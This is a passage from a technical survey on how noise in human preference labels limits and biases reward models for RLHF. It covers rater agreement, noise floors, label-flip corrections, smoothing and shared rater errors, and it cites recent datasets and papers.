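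Newer datasets differ more in how they treat ties than in how often raters contradict each other. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer-science students label 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, with two students per pair. The two students gave the same answer, including "no preference", on 59 percent of pairs and chose opposite responses on 19 percent. On the remaining 22 percent, only one student had a preference. Since 20 percent of all labels were "no preference", both students must have given that answer on about 9 percent of pairs. Excluding every pair with a "no preference" label raises agreement to about 72 percent (50/69), close to the InstructGPT figure.

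The same effect is larger in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compares research ideas written by AI systems. Two people gave exactly the same verdict on 44 percent of comparisons and contradicted each other on 10 percent. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80 percent agreement between people on 300 samples of preference data.

With more than two options, the agreement rate between raters is still the lower bound on the best possible accuracy, but the upper bound changes. In *SocialArena* (2026), a benchmark of social intelligence, three raters chose among four labels. All three agreed on 39.2 percent of samples, exactly two agreed on 52.5 percent, and none agreed on 8.3 percent. Two raters picked at random from the three therefore agree with probability $a$ = 0.392 + 0.525/3, or about 57 percent. For four labels the upper bound is $(1+\sqrt{3(4a-1)})/4$, so the best possible accuracy is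 between 57 and 74 percent.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind two public datasets that had previously included only combined labels. MultiPref has four raters for each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of about 12,000. They called a pair diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The shares of diverging pairs aren't disagreement rates between two raters, because a larger group is more likely to contain a dissenter. On a pair that splits raters 90–10, two raters disagree 18 percent of the time, but a group of four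 contains both views 34 percent of the time.

### One rater's inconsistency and differences between raters

Disagreement between raters can come from people who hold different but stable preferences, or from people who would each give a different answer on another day. Let $q_r$ be the probability that rater $r$ prefers A when asked about the pair. The Brier floor then splits into two parts:

$$p(1-p)=\mathbb E[q_r(1-q_r)]+\mathrm{Var}(q_r).$$

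The first part measures how inconsistent individual raters are, and the second measures how much raters differ from each other. If raters who don't remember their first choice make it again with probability $s$, the parts equal $(1-s)/2$ and $(s-a)/2$. Raters who agree with each other 73 percent of the time ($a = 0.73$) and with themselves 85 percent of the time ($s = 0.85$) would have a floor of 0.135, with 0.075 from inconsistency and 0.060 from differences. In the admissions pair, income decides every label, so each $q_r$ is 0 or 1 and the whole 0.21 comes from differences between raters.

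Measuring $s$ requires the same people to label the same pairs twice, and few preference datasets include such repeats. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small study of this kind. Participants compared two responses to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to their personal details and one without. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 pairs again, with their earlier judgments hidden. They preferred the same response on 68.0 percent of the pairs. The rate was 73.9 percent where the first preference was "much better" and 58.6 percent where it was "slightly better", but these groups had only 46 and 29 pairs, so the difference could be due to chance. The study seems to count a switch from preferring one response to "about the same" as a change, so outright reversals may be rarer than 32 percent.

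Taken at face value, the 68 percent figure implies that inconsistency within raters is 0.16 on the Brier scale, more than the entire floor implied by 73 percent agreement between raters. The two figures come from different people and different pairs, so one can't be subtracted from the other. But the participants behind the 68 percent figure were judging answers to their own questions and knew what they had meant, so missing information about the user can't explain why they changed their minds.

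Other evidence on repeat judgements is less direct. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study also rated each response separately on a scale from 1 to 5, at a different time. The preference implied by a student's two ratings matched that student's direct choice on 60 percent of pairs, about as often as two different students made the same direct choice. The 60 percent figure understates how stable the students were, because ratings often tie and the format had changed as well as the time. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that even qualified evaluators often gave inconsistent or circular preferences when comparing complex, high-quality answers.

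Two studies of other tasks found that people agreed with themselves more than with each other. In the Twitter study, self-agreement was higher than agreement between annotators in all but one dataset. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people how similar two responses were, then repeated some pairs after a delay with the order reversed. Each annotator's judgments were highly stable, but the correlation between annotators was only 0.45 for similarity of meaning. People may be more consistent when they judge similarity than when they judge quality.

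### What inconsistent raters do to majority labels

Ghafouri and colleagues, whose work on missing preferences was discussed earlier, searched PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies, for cases where one person had scored an identical exchange more than once. One person gave a routine greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 44 such cases, all selected because the scores differed by at least 15 points, and judged that 25 had no real preference behind them. That selection means the cases don't show how common inconsistency is. The paper's overall rates for PRISM don't settle that either, because they differ widely. In the main table, 136 of 683 near-identical cases are inconsistent (20 percent), but in a robustness check at the same similarity threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 are (55 percent).

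Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. The researchers found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning and compared each person's two ratings within a pair. In 71 percent of the 281 comparisons, the ratings were within 15 points of each other on the 100-point scale, and in 17 percent they were more than 30 points apart. Some of the gaps may come from real differences in wording, but the results suggest that most repeat ratings are fairly close, though a sizeable minority are not.

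Their best-known result, that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts, is harder to support. In the appendix, the researchers repeatedly draw five raters for each prompt and compare the majority verdicts with those from the full pool. The verdict changes for 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms when they draw only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they draw only from the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half therefore changes 17 verdicts, or 11 percent. The 18.6 percent figure matches the sum of both counts, 28 out of 150. Likewise, the reported shift of 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves' average ratings, and dropping one half would move the overall average by roughly half of that.

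The filter doesn't use repeated labels either. It scores raters by comparing how much their ratings vary across different prompts on the same theme with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. A careful rater who distinguishes a mild question about self-harm from a dangerous one can therefore look inconsistent. Majority verdicts do change with the choice of raters here, but it isn't clear that the removed raters were the noisy ones.

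### Missing information and the choice of procedure

A rater may also lack information that would settle the choice. For example, one HelpSteer2 prompt asks the model to "pretend you are a postgresql server". One response describes the database in the first person, and the other imitates its command line. Either could be what the user wanted, so raters have to guess. Some raters always guess the same way, which produces differences between raters. Others change their guess from one time to the next, so their own labels are inconsistent.

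The noise floor depends on the model's inputs, and adding inputs can only lower it or leave it unchanged. If $p_z$ is the preference probability given the original inputs and some extra information $z$, adding $z$ lowers the Brier floor by the variance of $p_z$. In the admissions example, adding the student's income would lower the floor from 0.21 to 0. A weaker clue, such as where the student lives, would lower it less. If half of the students live in areas where 90 percent prefer A and half in areas where 50 percent do, adding the area as an input lowers the floor to (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17.

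Rater identity is one such input. *PluriHarms* (2026), the paper that introduced the harm ratings, found that models tailored to individual raters predicted ratings significantly better than models of the consensus. This would not happen if raters differed only by chance. Identity is most useful if the system will serve the same people, or people it can match to them.

Context about a rater helps only a model that has learned to use it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gave existing reward models each participant's question and personal details, and they predicted the preferred response only 58.8 percent of the time. A small model trained on other participants' choices reached 72.8 percent. Both figures are for pairs labeled "much better", where raters repeated their own choice 73.9 percent of the time. If that rate holds generally, the bounds put the best possible accuracy for predicting a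 known rater between 74 and 85 percent, so the small model could be near its limit or 12 points below it.

If raters don't know what the user meant, giving that information only to the reward model won't help, because the labels still reflect the raters' guesses. The developer has to give it to the raters, which changes the labels as well. Inoshita therefore defines the floor relative to a population of raters, a guideline, a context and a set of labels. Clearer instructions can reduce disagreement about what counts as good, and extra time can help when some raters miss a mistake that others catch. Bai and colleagues, for example, report that their crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken links, apparently without checking them.

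Researchers disagree on whether comparing two responses gives more reliable labels than rating each one. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no advantage for comparisons. Students in their study agreed on 59 percent of direct choices and 54 percent of choices derived from ratings. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgements, found more agreement between rankings built from comparisons than between those built from ratings. Individual annotators' rankings correlated with the consensus at 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. Some raters in that study gave extreme scores 10 percent of the time and others 81 percent. Comparisons largely avoid such differences in how people use the scale.

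A lower floor isn't always an improvement. If a developer told raters to always prefer the longer response, they would agree almost perfectly and the floor would be close to zero, but the labels wouldn't measure quality.

### Disagreement as information and as error

Zhang and colleagues argue that most disagreement reflects what different people want, and that developers lose information by treating it as noise. After studying 100 diverging pairs each from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, they listed ten causes of disagreement and used them to label new samples of 50 pairs, where each pair could have several causes. The most common was the amount of detail, which applied to 38 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2. Formatting applied to 20 and 32 percent respectively, underspecified prompts to 20 and 22 percent, and errors in a response, which some raters may miss or consider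 minor, to 14 and 24 percent. On this view, a reward model should predict a distribution of judgements for each response, so that it can detect divisive answers.

These percentages show that most disputed pairs contain something reasonable people could disagree about, but not that the raters disagreed for that reason. The researchers inferred the causes from the prompts and responses, and raters who are tired or reading too quickly can also disagree about two responses that differ in length. Repeated labels would help separate the explanations, since someone who dislikes long answers should choose the short one again a week later. The three-day repeat study suggests that much of the disagreement involves choices raters would not repeat.

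Some disagreement between annotators is plainly error. Inoshita models this error by assuming that each annotator sometimes gives a label unrelated to the text. In GoEmotions, a dataset of short online comments labeled by emotion, removing the estimated error lowers one estimate of the error floor for seven emotion categories from 25.8 to 19.7 percent. But the method cannot confirm that the removed labels were mistakes. The choice of estimator matters even more, since another estimator puts the floor at 39.1 percent for the same data.

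A single 70–30 split gives no indication of its cause. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, describe a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which each prompt has its own noise scale $\tau(x)$:

$$p=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\tau(x)}\right).$$

A reward difference of 0.85 with a noise scale of 1 gives a preference probability of 0.70, and so does a difference of 1.70 with a noise scale of 2. Collecting more yes-or-no labels on the pair would make the estimate of that probability more precise, but it wouldn't show whether the preference is slight or is strong and obscured by noise. Asking raters how strongly they feel could help. Khorasani and colleagues train on such answers together with a noise scale estimated from the prompt, though they don't claim that this estimate recovers the true noise in the labels.

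When repeated labels show that raters differ from one another, it seems best to treat those differences as information, and to treat each rater's own inconsistency as noise. Both raise the lowest error a reward model can be expected to reach when it is measured against single labels.

### Why a reward model can score above human agreement

Benchmark developers often score a model against the majority label of several raters, or keep only the pairs on which raters agree. Both practices allow a higher maximum score than scoring against one randomly chosen rater, which benchmarks seldom do. The table shows the best possible accuracy for the two earlier cases, in which two raters agree 73 percent of the time.

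| Benchmark labels | Every pair splits 84–16 | 46% unanimous, 54% evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 84% | 73% |
| Majority of three raters | 93% | 73% |
| Only pairs on which three raters agree | 99% | 89% |

A majority vote helps in the first case because it usually cancels a single dissenting label. It doesn't help with evenly split pairs, where the majority of three labels is as random as one label. Keeping only unanimous pairs removes three quarters of the evenly split ones, but the other quarter remains because the raters agree by chance.

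Some filters raise measured agreement even when labels are random. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected three to five labels per pair on a six-point scale from "much better" to "much worse". They kept the three that agreed most and discarded pairs where even those three were far apart. Weighted kappa on the remaining 40,476 pairs was 0.89, which they attribute to strict recruitment and quality control as well as to filtering. If raters had only chosen between A and B, any five labels would have included three that matched, so even random labels would have appeared to agree perfectly. A six-point scale weakens this effect but doesn't remove it, so 0.89 doesn't measure how well two new raters would agree.

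A model can also match a particular set of raters better than other people do. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes models that classify recordings of brain activity and exceeded the usual agreement between experts on one dataset. A single team had labelled that dataset, and the models had learned the team's judgement. Similarly, Bai and colleagues found that their largest reward model, trained on crowdworkers' preference labels, agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Averaging over many workers' labels presumably removed some of their individual noise.

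On a separate set of comparisons written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the same group's reward model scored 86 percent. The mean human score, reported elsewhere, was 75 percent, but it describes a typical person working alone, so the difference doesn't show that the model is more accurate than a group of people or a careful expert. The model's most confident mistakes were on comparisons where an honest "I don't know" was better than a fluent answer with subtle errors.

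High scores can also come from cues that have nothing to do with preference. Wang and colleagues note that the best models exceed 95 percent on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, but warn that it contains such cues. In its maths section, the correct answers appear in a box and the incorrect ones follow the heading "# Answer", so a model can distinguish them without checking the maths.

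## What label noise does to the reward that is learned

More labels on the admissions pair would leave the noise floor at 0.21, but they would give an almost exact estimate of $p$, which determines the difference between the two rewards under Bradley–Terry. The learned reward can therefore be accurate even when noise makes single labels hard to predict. If label errors are independent and leave the average label at $p$, they cause variance between training runs, which more data reduces. Errors that move the average label away from $p$ cause bias unless the training loss allows for them.

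### Errors that average out

If $n$ raters label one pair, the share who pick A has variance $p(1-p)/n$. For the admissions pair, the typical error in that share is 4.6 percentage points with 100 raters and 0.46 points with 10,000.

Most datasets have one label per pair, so the averaging must happen across pairs. When thousands of pairs compare a response that cites a source with one that doesn't, they all adjust the same weights, and their errors largely cancel. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and a linear scoring head on a frozen language model can represent the true rewards, the head's expected log loss after $n$ pairs is about $k/(2n)$ above the floor, where $k$ is the number of weights in the head. This is a standard large-sample result. With 2,000 weights, the expected loss would be about 0.01 above the floor after 100,000 pairs and 0.001 after a million. Fully fine-tuned networks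 don't follow this formula exactly.

The formula doesn't contain the noise level because disagreement carries information about the size of a reward difference. Estimating the difference from $n$ labels gives a variance of about $1/(np(1-p))$, which is 4.8/$n$ at $p=0.70$ and 21/$n$ at $p=0.95$. Near-unanimous labels show that one response is much better, but they give little information about how much better.

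Independence matters as much as the centring, because the habits of a fixed group of raters don't average out as they label more pairs.

### Random flips

Now suppose that something reverses each label with probability $\varepsilon$, regardless of its content. Raters might click the wrong button, for example. The recorded label favours A if the rater prefers A and no flip occurs, or if the rater prefers B and a flip does occur. The probability of a recorded label for A is therefore

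$$q=(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p.$$

If the true probability of preferring A is $p=0.8$ and the flip rate is $\varepsilon=0.2$, the recorded probability is $q = 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.68$. In general, $q-\tfrac12=(1-2\varepsilon)(p-\tfrac12)$. A therefore stays the majority choice as long as fewer than half the labels flip, but its margin over one half shrinks, in this example from 0.30 to 0.18. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) uses a more general version with a separate flip rate for each direction.

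A developer who knows $\varepsilon$ can recover $p$ as $(q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The division multiplies the variance of any sampling error in $q$ by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, so the number of labels needed for a given precision grows by roughly the same factor, which is 2.8 at a flip rate of 20 percent, 6.3 at 30 percent and 25 at 40 percent. This factor is exact for evenly split pairs but too low for one-sided pairs, because flips also make their labels more variable.

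The table shows the effect of flipping 20 percent of the labels. The fourth column is the reward difference that a plain Bradley–Terry model would learn from unlimited data with this noise.

| True $p$ | Recorded $q$ | True reward difference | Learned reward difference | Labels needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 2.9× |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 3.8× |
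| 0.95 | 0.77 | 2.94 | 1.21 | 10.4× |

### How flips turn into bias

The gap between the third and fourth columns is bias, since it remains with unlimited data. Small differences keep about 60 percent of their size here, while large ones keep much less. No learned difference can exceed 1.39, however much better one response is, because at least 20 percent of the recorded labels favour the other one. If every difference shrank by the same factor instead, the rewards would keep their order and need only rescaling.

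Uneven shrinkage can even reverse the order of two responses. Suppose responses C, D, E and F have true rewards of 0, 1.39, 2.77 and 3.50, and raters compare D with C, E with D, and F with C. From unlimited labels with 20 percent flips, a plain fit puts D 0.75 above C and E 0.75 above D, so E ends up 1.51 above C. It puts F only 1.28 above C, which ranks F below E even though F's true reward is 0.73 higher. Collecting more labels on the same three comparisons would only make the mistake more certain. Comparing E and F directly would help, because most labels on a pair still favor the better response when 20 percent of preferences are flipped.

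Real prompts seldom have such chains of comparisons, but a network links pairs through shared features, so the same conflict can arise. Random flips leave the order unchanged only if the model is flexible enough to fit each pair's recorded probability, or if the loss accounts for the flips.

### Experiments that corrupt labels on purpose

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30 percent of labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9 and 95.4 percent of their peak accuracy. These percentages overstate the models' robustness because random guessing is right half the time. If a model's peak accuracy is 70 percent, guessing achieves 71 percent of that peak, and a model that keeps 78.9 percent of it is right only 55 percent of the time. The 78.9 percent figure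 came from Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. The chat-tuned version of the same model kept 92.7 percent on the same data.

The predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 as the flip rate rose, which is what the algebra implies. Those from HH-RLHF and LMSYS, a dataset of user votes, moved fastest, and Shen and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF may have been noisier to begin with. Added flips combine with existing ones. If 20 percent of labels were already reversed at random, flipping a random 30 percent of all labels would bring the total reversed to 38 percent.

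Calibration error measures the gap between predicted probabilities and how often the predictions come true. For models trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by an AI system, it fell from 0.183 without added label flips to 0.086 with 30 percent of labels flipped. The model trained on the original labels was presumably overconfident on the test pairs, which came from RewardBench, and the flips offset some of that by shrinking predictions toward 0.5. They didn't improve the reward. The researchers point out that a model can reach zero calibration error by always predicting the average label, which is 0.5 on their test because it includes each pair in both orders.

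In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on HelpSteer2, where labels run from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better), after replacing a share of the labels with random draws from the seven levels. A random draw reverses a preference only three times in seven, so replacing half the labels reverses about 21 percent of them and turns another 7 percent into ties.

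| Labels replaced at random | Directions reversed | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.843 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 |

With half the labels replaced, the model kept three quarters of its advantage over guessing. With 25 percent replaced, the score dropped by nearly 4 points on RewardBench but matched the clean baseline on a second benchmark, RM-Bench (0.655 against 0.654). The paper describes the 25 percent result as matching the baseline, which is true only on RM-Bench. With one score per setting, it is hard to tell how much of the RewardBench drop is due to noise. In another test, which moved labels one level up or down, the score was 0.808 with 75 percent of labels moved and 0.846 with all of them moved. These moves probably did so little damage because they never reverse a preference.

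Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, tested label noise of up to 40 percent with 40,000 training pairs. If the noise consists of random flips, those pairs at 40 percent noise carry about as much information as 1,600 clean ones when preferences are close to even. Their method builds the reward from a small number of non-negative factors, which limits what the model can fit. At 40 percent noise, it beat a plain Bradley–Terry model by up to 16.7 percent. Trained on just 1,000 pairs, it matched the plain model trained on 20,000 pairs on RewardBench. Both results probably arise because the restricted model has less variance, which heavy noise and scarce data both raise. The restriction also adds bias wherever the true reward doesn't fit the restricted form.

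### Errors that depend on the pair

Real raters make more errors on some comparisons than on others. A rater choosing between a meeting request with the right time and one with the wrong time will seldom err. *CleanRM* contrasts such a pair with one in which the first response gives practical help and the second gives sympathy. It treats practical help as the true preference and votes for sympathy as noise. That treatment depends on what the reward model is meant to learn. A developer who wants to predict what people prefer would count those votes as part of $p$.

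Bradley–Terry already allows for more disagreement on close pairs, but an error rate that varies for other reasons, such as the length of a response or the difficulty of checking it, is harder to handle. If two pairs both have $p=0.8$ but flip rates of 5 and 35 percent, the recorded probabilities are 0.77 and 0.59, and a plain fit learns a much weaker preference on the second pair. If the errors also favour one side, they can reverse the majority. Suppose 80 percent of raters would prefer a correct answer after checking it, but 60 percent of those raters miss the mistake in its fluent rival and choose the rival. The correct answer then gets only 32 percent of the labels, and collecting more labels of the same kind won't correct this.

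Large models add a second difficulty because they can memorise individual labels. Log loss on a yes-or-no label keeps falling as the predicted probability of that label approaches 1. A network with enough capacity can push that probability close to 1 for every training pair, even when the label is wrong. The label errors then no longer cancel, and they affect the model's predictions on similar new pairs, where they appear as variance.

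It is less clear how much memorising happens in practice. In the experiment by Afsharrad and colleagues, the fit to the training labels got worse as random noise increased, and with fully random labels it barely improved in five epochs. A model that memorised everything would have fitted even the random labels. By contrast, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, trained small networks on top of a frozen reward model with 20 percent of the labels flipped, and attributed the poor results of plain training to memorised errors.

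Shrinkage of predictions toward 0.5 is a simpler explanation than memorising, and it fits the paper's figures at least as well. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, plain training had a mean squared error of 0.089 on clean test labels, and the paper's method had 0.057. Flipping 20 percent of the training labels moves a prediction from $p$ to $0.2+0.6p$, which adds $0.04(2p-1)^2$ to the squared error. If 0.057 is close to the lowest achievable error on clean labels, the average of $(2p-1)^2$ is about 0.77, so shrinkage alone adds 0.031. The observed gap is 0.032. On the other two datasets, the same calculation gives a larger gap than the one observed. Memorising is therefore not needed to explain these results, though they don't rule it out.

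### Where the 39 percent figure comes from

The optimal-transport paper also estimates how noisy existing datasets are, and puts HH-RLHF at 38.97 percent. This is the share of samples (125,334 of 321,600) flagged by Cleanlab, an open-source tool that looks for labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions. The paper reports no human check of the flagged samples and gives few details of the classifier.

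A flag can mean that the label is wrong, that the classifier is wrong, or that the inputs don't determine the label. The third possibility is serious here, because the paper's method scores one response at a time, while HH-RLHF contains comparisons between two responses. The sample count is about twice the number of comparisons in the dataset, which suggests that the researchers labelled each chosen response as good and each rejected one as bad. But whether a response was chosen depends on the response it was compared with, which the classifier then wouldn't see.

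Suppose the raters make no mistakes, the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution of quality, and the classifier is given each response's exact rank but not the rank of the response it was paired with. A response that is better than 60 percent of the others loses 40 percent of its comparisons. Averaged over all ranks, the best possible predictions contradict 25 percent of the labels, even though every label is correct. Cleanlab applies confidence thresholds, so it wouldn't flag all of these labels, but a less capable classifier would contradict more of them.

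The paper's other estimates fit this explanation. The estimate is 47.77 percent for SHP, which is built from comparisons of Reddit posts, and 1.44 to 6.09 percent for the three datasets in which each response has its own rating or severity level. Label format perfectly separates the datasets with high estimates from those with low ones, so it could account for much of the difference. HH-RLHF may well be noisy, given the 63 percent agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, but 39 percent isn't a measured rate of wrong labels.

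The method uses the estimated noise rate to decide how much data to ignore. Optimal transport matches one set of points to another so that the total difference between matched points is as small as possible. Here it matches labelled samples to the model's predictions, and the difference is larger if the texts differ in meaning or the label differs from the prediction. The method matches only a share of the samples, equal to one minus the estimated noise rate, and gives the rest no weight. It had the lowest squared error of all the methods tested on each of three datasets with added label flips, but those datasets didn't include HH-RLHF.

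Filtering reduces variance if the dropped labels are random errors, but it adds bias if they are minority preferences, because these also contradict the labels on similar texts. In the admissions example, the filter could drop the low-income students' labels. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes that clean samples are more consistent with their neighbours than noisy ones, and that systematic noise could break this assumption.

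### Smoothing, correction and soft labels

Label smoothing replaces the training targets 1 and 0 with softer ones, such as 0.9 and 0.1. This shifts the average label just as randomly flipping 10% of labels would, although developers often describe smoothing as a defence against noisy labels. If the true value is 0.8 and noise has lowered the average label to 0.68, smoothing by 0.1 lowers it further, to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.68 = 0.644. Smoothing does stop the model from pushing a memorised label towards certainty, because the best prediction for a single label is now 0.9 or 0.1. It therefore reduces variance but adds bias towards 0.5. It needs no estimate of the flip rate, but it helps only if overconfidence is a bigger problem than bias.

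The evidence for label smoothing is mixed. Duan and colleagues compared it with a plain Bradley–Terry loss on two small Gemma models, training each on 40,000 and then on 400,000 pairs. Smoothing raised the RewardBench average in three of the four settings, by 0.9 to 2.4 points, and lowered it by 3.4 points in the fourth. It lowered accuracy in all four settings on a set of comparisons for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On new pairs from the training distribution, it changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

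Loss correction tries to undo the flips. Let $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ be the model's losses if the label is 1 or 0. With equal flip rates in both directions, the corrected loss in *CleanRM* for a recorded label of 1 is

$$\tilde\ell_1=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_1-\varepsilon\,\ell_0}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

and swapping $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ gives the loss for a recorded 0. For a prediction of 0.70 and 20 percent flips, the losses of 0.36 and 1.20 become 0.07 and 1.49. If the original label was 1, the recorded label is 1 in 80 percent of cases, and the average corrected loss is 0.8 × 0.07 + 0.2 × 1.49 = 0.36, the same as without flips. The bias is gone.

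The correction increases variance. The gap between the two losses grows from 0.85 to 1.41, a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so a label's influence on the loss has 2.8 times the variance for the same mix of labels, the same factor as before. The corrected log loss also has no lower limit. As the prediction for a recorded 1 approaches certainty, the subtracted term grows without bound, so a network that memorises labels can push its training loss towards minus infinity. Early stopping or a penalty on large rewards prevents this but introduces some bias.

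Another version, forward correction, keeps the same loss function but changes the prediction. It trains $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\sigma(\hat d)$ to match the recorded labels, where $\hat d$ is the predicted reward difference and $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. This loss can't fall below zero, and minimizing it recovers the true difference given unlimited data and the correct flip rate.

Both versions depend on knowing the flip rate. If the true rate is 10 percent and the developer assumes 20, a pair with $p=0.8$ has a recorded probability of 0.74, which the correction turns into 0.90. A larger overestimate can do more damage. If the developer assumed the 39 percent figure for a dataset whose real flip rate was 20 percent, the correction could only fit recorded probabilities between 0.39 and 0.61. It would then push the reward difference towards infinity for every pair on which more than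 about 68 percent of raters agree.

Using soft labels from several raters avoids having to guess a noise rate. If four of five raters prefer A, the training target is 0.8. Log loss is linear in the label, so training on 0.8 is the same as averaging the losses for the five separate labels. The target is centred on the raters' preference probability, and if the raters are independent, its variance is a fifth of a single label's. A majority vote would instead turn 0.8 into 1. Soft labels don't correct flips or shared mistakes, though, so if all five raters miss the same error, the target will be confident and wrong.

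Some developers instead derive a soft label from how strongly one rater feels. In a scheme described by Afsharrad and colleagues, the four levels from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" become 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. This reduces variance if strong feelings go with wide agreement, but adds bias if they don't, as when a rater feels strongly about something that divides people. Their own method learns the boundaries between levels from the data, but assumes that the same boundaries fit all raters. Neither approach was consistently better on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2. With Llama, the learned boundaries scored 0.843 and the fixed labels 0.722, but with Zephyr they scored 0.768 and 0.807.

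### Estimating the noise from a small clean set

In general, noisy labels alone aren't enough to identify an error rate that varies from sample to sample. If 68 percent of labels favour A, the true share could be 80 percent with 20 percent of labels flipped, or 68 percent with none flipped. *CleanRM* adds a few labels assumed to be correct, for example from an expert audit.

The method first trains a small network to predict two error rates for each response, one for good responses labelled bad and one for the reverse. It uses these rates to convert each noisy label into an estimate of the clean one. With both rates at 20 percent, a recorded 1 becomes (1 − 0.2)/0.6 = 1.33 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.33. Neither value is a possible label, but on average the converted labels equal the clean ones. The method again uses optimal transport, adjusting the predicted rates until the converted labels,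 together with the texts, match the clean set as closely as possible. It then trains the reward model with the corrected loss.

In the experiments, 5 percent of the training labels stayed clean and the rest were corrupted at rates that varied with the text. The table shows $R^2$ on clean test labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
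|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Corrected loss, one error rate for all | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Forward correction, separate error rates | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| *CleanRM*, separate error rates | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Allowing the error rate to vary raised $R^2$ over the single-rate correction by 0.243 on HelpSteer, 0.060 on UltraFeedback and 0.114 on PKU-SafeRLHF, so a uniform flip rate describes the noise in this experiment poorly. However, the comparison favours the method, because the researchers set the corruption rates with a reward model's predictions, and another network could plausibly learn that pattern. Human errors may be less regular. The baselines also don't include a model trained on the clean 5 percent alone, which would have no bias from the flips but higher variance. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much the noisy 95 percent contributed.

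Pan and colleagues prove that the corrected loss is unbiased if the estimated rates are correct and the two rates for each response sum to less than 1. The sum can stay below 1 even if most raters miss a mistake. In the example of the fluent wrong answer, 60 percent of the raters who would prefer the correct answer choose its rival and nobody errs the other way, so the rates sum to 0.6. The same algebra then recovers the true 0.8 by dividing the recorded 0.32 by 0.4. Getting the rates right is harder, and any error in them becomes an error in the reward. Rates estimated from a small clean set depend on the sample, which adds variance, and if the set covers only some kinds of prompt, the rates will be biased on the others. The clean labels also reflect the auditors' preferences, so any mistake the auditors share with the original raters goes into the reward uncorrected. The proof covers only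 responses scored one at a time, and Pan and colleagues leave preference pairs to future work.

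## Bias that more data of the same kind does not remove

A reward model trained with a correction for random label flips still learns the mistakes that all the raters share, however many labels they provide. More labels of the same kind also don't help if a single reward function can't represent what the raters want, or if the network relies on the wrong feature of a response. These errors all belong to the bias term, but they need different remedies.

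### Errors that raters share

Take the earlier example of the fluent wrong answer, where the correct answer gets only 32 percent of the labels although 80 percent of raters would prefer it after checking. The table compares a model that has learned the 0.32 with one that predicts 0.80:

| Source of test labels | Model that predicts 0.32 | Model that predicts 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| The same raters | 68% accuracy, Brier score 0.218 | 32% accuracy, Brier score 0.448 |
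| Raters who check | 20% accuracy, Brier score 0.390 | 80% accuracy, Brier score 0.160 |

When tested on labels from the same raters, the biased model reaches the noise floor exactly, so no model can have a better expected score and the test does not reveal the bias at all. This would happen with any numbers, because if training and test raters make the same mistakes, the gap between the mean prediction and the test raters' preference probability goes to zero as the model learns them. To find the bias, a developer needs labels from people with more time or expertise, or pairs built so that the better response is known.

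In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs of responses that differ mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. A language model rewrote a response to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions in a pair had been through a rewrite. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with the choices of four reward models trained on the Skywork preference data.

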